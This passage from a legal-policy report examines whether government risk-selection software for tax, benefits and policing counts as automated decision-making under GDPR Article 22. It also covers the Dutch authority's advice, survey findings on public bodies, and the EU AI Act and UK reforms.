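This solution is practical, and it works well for taxpayers whose returns are correct, since an official would have reached the same figure. It works less well for those who make mistakes. Suppose a woman who pays tax at 37% forgets to claim a €3,000 deduction. The computer calculates her tax from the return and charges her €1,110 too much. Her low-risk profile did not set that amount, but because of it no official read the return, and an official might have noticed the mistake.

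The authority partly deals with this problem elsewhere in its advice. Agencies must consider the citizen's interests too, so their software should also detect signs that someone has made a mistake to their own disadvantage. It should also pick out cases where a large or unexpected bill could force someone into irreversible steps, so that the person can respond first. Few of the selectors described so far do anything like this.

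Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) report in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* that legal scholars have criticised the authority's reading. F. Çapkurt objects that some of the five conditions are general GDPR duties that have no bearing on whether Article 22 applies. She also notes that the test in SCHUFA is how strongly the score influences what the official does, whereas the authority's test is how well the official understands the score. An official may understand a model perfectly and still do whatever it indicates. Zwenne, van der Voorn and Zamani see merit in both readings, but think the case law better supports treating selection as a decision in its own right when it significantly affects someone.

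Çapkurt also argues that the advice neglects fundamental rights, since the Dutch constitution requires an act of parliament for intrusions into private life. The authority replied that it had considered those rights and had been answering questions about a specific tax process. The government accepted the authority's advice in December 2024 and asked public bodies to apply the safeguards. This settled Dutch policy, but courts can still disagree with the advice.

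### What public bodies believe

In December 2025 the research firm Pro Facto reported on how agencies were applying the advice. Drouen and colleagues sent questionnaires to 86 members of a network of public service providers and received 36 full replies. Of the 50 members who answered the question of whether they used automated risk selection, 22% said yes, 68% said no and 10% did not know. The researchers also held group discussions with staff from 11 organisations.

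Many of these organisations saw no link between selection and the assessment that followed. In their view, the software only sets priorities, and an official handles a selected file like any other. The researchers found that the Article 22 ban did not appear to apply to the tools described to them, but they had not examined the tools in use, and some organisations were still working out which ones they had. The network had commissioned the study, and the low response limits what can be concluded about the other organisations.

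In one example from the study, software sends a case to an inspector, who reads the file, visits the person at home and may later impose a fine. The organisations stressed how many steps separate the software from the fine. But if the inspector visits every selected person without considering whether the selection was justified, the software has in effect decided who gets a home visit. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that is a fully automated decision and unlawful without a specific legal basis.

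Some organisations withhold the selection rules from staff to keep them impartial, as the British and Dutch benefits offices did with their scores. This conflicts with the authority's requirement that officials understand the rules and check whether the assumption behind a flag is true of the person concerned. Colorado's division of work, in which normally only the staff who choose the cases see the score, is one way to resolve this conflict.

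Most of the organisations interviewed did not systematically test whether their rules discriminated in practice. One wanted its selection to be no more than 50% effective, because it feared that a higher rate would mean looking too narrowly at certain groups. But the effectiveness rate does not measure how narrowly a selector looks, since a selector could be right 90% of the time while choosing evenly from all groups, or 30% of the time while choosing from only one.

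The organisations also did not mention risk selection in their final decisions, and all but one struggled with how much to tell people. Some thought telling people would be unhelpful, partly because they believed selection did not affect the result, but the people affected cannot test that belief if they are not told about the selection.

Even people who find out that an algorithm selected them may have no decision to appeal. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands*, a chapter on automated administrative decisions in Dutch law, that a public body's use of an algorithm is not a "decision" under the general act on administrative law. A taxpayer can challenge the assessment before an administrative court, but must go to a civil court to challenge the selection system. "Decision" therefore has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law than in the GDPR.

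### Does selection harm anyone before an official acts?

In several of the systems described earlier, selection affects people before anyone looks at the file, although agencies often defend it by saying that nothing happens until then. The Dutch benefits office held back payments to new applicants whom its model selected, and the IRS freezes the refund in most of its audits of low-income tax credits. Under the Dutch authority's conditions, a person would have to consider the case before an agency held back the money, unless a law allowed otherwise.

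A delay that barely matters to one person can be serious for another. The authority did not consider a late tax assessment significant, but a parent who cannot pay for childcare may lose a job while waiting for a decision. According to the European guidelines, processing that has little effect on most people can significantly affect vulnerable ones. Under Article 22, the test is what a type of decision could do to people, so an agency cannot rely on most applicants having coped.

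The argument is stronger when an agency pays as usual and checks later. A selected person who declared everything correctly may have to send only a few documents. The authority is right that people have no claim to keep an error hidden, but checks can also introduce errors, for example when an official reduces a benefit because the recipient did not answer a letter.

Suppose 2% of checks on correct returns end in a wrongful correction. Someone with a 5% chance of being checked each year has about a 1% chance of a wrongful correction over ten years. If one flag gets that person checked every year, the chance rises to 18%. Each check is no more harmful than before, but the overall risk is 18 times as high, and no official may have decided that this person should face it. This is why the authority treats repeated selection differently from a single check.

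The argument fails completely for people who lose out because the system doesn't select them, since no official will act later. The worker who forgot the deduction has lost €1,110, and anyone whose benefit is too low keeps losing money. Pels Rijcken pointed out that missing out on an advantage can also count as a disadvantage. It is uncertain whether a court would treat not being selected as a significant effect, since the person could have applied correctly and can still object.

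An agency therefore has to assess each consequence of its system separately, asking whether the software alone brings it about and how much it could affect someone. A later phone call about a receipt would then fall outside Article 22, while an automatic freeze on a family's income would probably fall within it.

### Police scores and the AI Act

Police work against crime falls under Directive 2016/680 rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive contains a similar ban, but it covers only decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only a law, not consent or a contract, can justify an automated decision, and that law must at least give the person the right to human intervention. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. An EU police force with a list like Chicago's would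 face the same dispute over whether being on it significantly affects a person, though tougher prosecution of people on the list would make the question easier to answer.

Risk selection that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR can still be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not depend on whether software decides alone. The listed high-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, several kinds of police assessment, and assessing risks posed by people who want to enter the EU. A system that only prepares a human assessment can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people.

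Developers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document and log how the system works, and design it for human oversight and appropriate accuracy. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision based on a system's output, even if an official made the decision. This partly fills a gap in the GDPR's right to an explanation, but it still covers only decisions that significantly affect the person asking.

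These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the main rules are Article 22 and national law. Drouen and colleagues found that most of the tools described to them were simple decision trees. A tree whose rules people wrote may fall outside the AI Act, as may the points formula in Los Angeles, but Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind.

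### Changes to Article 22 itself

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that a company can rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. This matters for lenders and online platforms, but a benefits or tax agency would still need a law that allows such decisions and includes safeguards. Article 22 would continue to cover only solely automated decisions with significant effects, so the change would not resolve the Dutch dispute. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal, and the existing wording applies until then.

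The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

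The new law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and as a significant effect, so a government could settle this way what the Dutch authorities are still debating.

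For Universal Credit advances, the definition appears to cover requests that the model does not flag, because paying an advance changes the claimant's legal position and no person considers the request. Few of these claimants will want to contest the payment. Claimants whose requests the model sends to an employee have more reason to complain, but the new safeguards apply to them only if the employee's involvement is not meaningful.
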